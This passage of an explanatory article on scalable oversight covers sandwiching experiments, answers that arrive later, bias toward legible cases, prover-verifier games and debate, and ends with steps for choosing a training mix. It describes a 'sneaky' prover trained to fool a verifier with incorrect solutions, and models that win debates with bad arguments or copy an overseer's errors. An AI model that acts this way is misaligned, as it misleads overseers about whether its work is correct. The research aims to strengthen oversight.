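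Finally, the ladder becomes a less reliable test the more it is used to choose between mixes. If the publisher tries ten training mixes and keeps the one with the best score on rung 3, part of that score is luck. The publisher should choose between mixes on rung 3 and save rung 4 for testing the winner.

### Experts who stand in for the truth

Sandwiching deliberately creates a case where overseers must work without labels but experts can check the result afterwards. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and stop when they believe they have succeeded. The experts judge the result only after the non-experts stop. The researchers can repeat this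 with other methods until they find one that non-experts can carry out correctly at the first attempt.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people could chat with a model but not train it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset. Bowman and colleagues used published estimates of expert accuracy instead of recruiting experts.

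| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers combined by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together did better than either alone, though not as well as experts. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, and 81% of those answers were right. An overseer who kept only those answers as "easy" training cases would have had wrong labels for nearly one in five.

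The experiment was also easier than a real task would be, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback removes a central difficulty, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. They also excluded one participant in each group who did much better than the others without help.

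The publisher could use sandwiching to test its way of choosing a training mix. The editor would choose the mix and train the model without consulting the statistician, who would score the model only at the end. Repeating this in chemistry, economics and other fields would show how often the editor's choices work. But success would show only that the procedure can close the gap between an editor and an expert. The procedure would still have to generalize to questions that experts can't answer, which is less likely if editors and experts share the same blind spots.

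### Questions whose answers arrive later

The answers to some hard cases eventually become known. For example, a replication may show whether a study's claim was right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing different training proxies on research problems that were solved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The researchers then know the answers, but the model can't have memorized them. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so more solved problems are available for testing them. But older models are also weaker, and a proxy that works for them may not work for their successors.

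Such answers are scarce and arrive slowly. Suppose researchers replicate 50 of the publisher's hard studies within three years, and the model was right about 45 of them. Its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight points. By then, the publisher may have replaced the model twice.

Replicated studies are a biased sample, because scientists tend to replicate studies that are famous, suspicious or cheap to repeat. A study that depends on a decade of observations may never be repeated. A replication can also contain the same mistake as the original if both teams trust the same faulty method. And some questions are never settled by later evidence. Later events can show whether a prediction was correct, but they often can't show whether the argument behind it was sound.

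### Legible cases differ in kind

An overseer who trains on cases that are easy to check also selects for traits other than low difficulty. Suppose 600 of the publisher's 800 easy studies are clinical trials and 200 rely on computer simulations, while 180 of the 200 hard ones rely on simulations. Simulation studies then make up 38% of deployment but only 25% of the easy training set. If the model does badly on hard studies, the cause could be their difficulty or the shortage of simulation studies in training.

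Importance weighting can correct the proportions of each kind of study, but the easy simulation studies still won't be typical of the rest, because they are the ones simple enough for an editor to follow. Building a separate series of difficulty levels for each kind of study is more informative, because a drop in accuracy between levels then doesn't just reflect a change in the kind of study.

Selecting training cases for legibility can also skew the proportion of each answer. An editor can be certain that a study is unsound after finding one fatal flaw, but has to check everything to be certain that it is sound. Of 100 unsound and 100 sound studies, the editor might be sure about 60 of the unsound ones and 20 of the sound ones. A training set of those 80 cases would be 75% unsound, and a model trained on it could learn to call too many studies unsound even though every label is right.

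Some cases are easy to label even though people can't justify the label in words. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of recognizing a face, which people do reliably. A training set restricted to answers with checkable explanations would leave out such cases, although their labels are good.

### Training models to write legible answers

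Developers can train a model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of choosing cases that people can already check. Training for correct answers alone can make answers harder to check. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

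Their remedy is a prover-verifier game between a large model that writes solutions and a small one that checks them. Each round has two stages:

1. The small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model, the prover, learns by reinforcement learning to play two roles. The helpful role earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

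The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, then go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge. The final helpful solutions were as legible as the original model's and considerably more accurate.

They were still less accurate than the solutions of the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of this loss in accuracy, which they call a legibility tax, came from making the same text both work out the answer and explain it. Kim and Lee therefore trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer.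 The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had no space to reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. Their measure counts a translation as faithful if it keeps the same final answer, so the explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached that answer. That is acceptable if the overseer only wants to know whether the answer is right, but not if they want to know what kind of reasoning the model has learned.

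Both games still need correct answers, because the rewards depend on them. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people became no better at judging the prover's solutions, though this comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. Where correct answers are unavailable, they suggest training on problems with known answers and hoping that legibility carries over, which they did not test. Legibility training on easy cases is therefore another training proxy. The people in the experiment also lacked only time, since they could have checked grade-school mathematics at leisure, whereas the publisher's editor would need explanations that make up for missing knowledge of statistics.

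### Decomposition and debate

Other methods of scalable oversight try to turn hard cases into easy ones. Decomposition splits a question into parts that people can judge separately. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so a human judge may only need to decide the one point that would settle the dispute. The publisher could split a hard study into questions about its sample, measurements and statistical method. The editor might answer the first two and send only the third to the statistician, who could then help label many more studies for the same fee.

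Bowkis and colleagues point out two limits of splitting a question into parts. Some parts will still be difficult to judge, so splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Judgements that may be wrong for the same reason are also hard to recombine, because checks that share a mistaken assumption can all miss the same flaw.

Oversight methods such as debate complement training on easy cases because they can test whether the skill transfers to hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that training on a proxy and using an oversight method to confirm transfer may be more efficient than training on that method's judgements. A debate about one hard study may take hours, which is practical for 50 test cases but not for every training example. Keeping the debates out of training also means the model hasn't practised winning them with bad arguments.

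### Choosing the mix

These considerations suggest an order in which an overseer can make decisions.

1. Find out which labels are reliable. Take a random sample from each kind of case and pay someone more expert to label it again, because the original overseer's confidence is a poor guide. If the labels are good everywhere, start from the deployment mix and add some extra cases of the kinds that are rare or slow to learn. In reinforcement learning, favour problems that the model solves some of the time.

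2. If many hard labels are wrong, find out whether the errors form a pattern. Random errors are a reason to favour easy cases on a small budget, but a large budget can average them out. Systematic errors are a reason to leave out the whole group of cases in which they occur. The editor's 60 errors all fall among 80 studies with impressive-looking methods, so the publisher can drop those 80 and keep the other 120 hard studies. That leaves 920 correctly labelled cases, which is better than training on the 800 easy ones alone.

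3. Spend the money for expert labels on the disputed group. Only there do the intended and the overseer-copying behaviour give different answers. Suppose the statistician correctly labels 40 of the 80 studies, and the publisher trains on 20 and tests on the other 20. A model that copies the editor would get about 5 of the test cases right, because the editor is right about a quarter of this group. A model that aims at the truth and succeeds 85% of the time would get about 17. Even such a small test separates the two.

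4. Compare the remaining candidate mixes on a ladder of difficulty. Prefer the mix whose accuracy declines least from rung to rung, and confirm the choice on a rung that played no part in it. If accuracy drops suddenly, buy labels around the drop and train on them, since more easy cases are unlikely to help.

5. Decide what the model may do above the last tested rung. The publisher could send those studies to outside reviewers, or publish the model's assessments with a warning and correct them when replications arrive. It can afford to learn from its mistakes because it can print a retraction. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with judging whether a powerful AI system is safe to deploy, where the first mistake could be catastrophic and there may be no chance to correct it. In that situation, an untested rung is a reason not to deploy.
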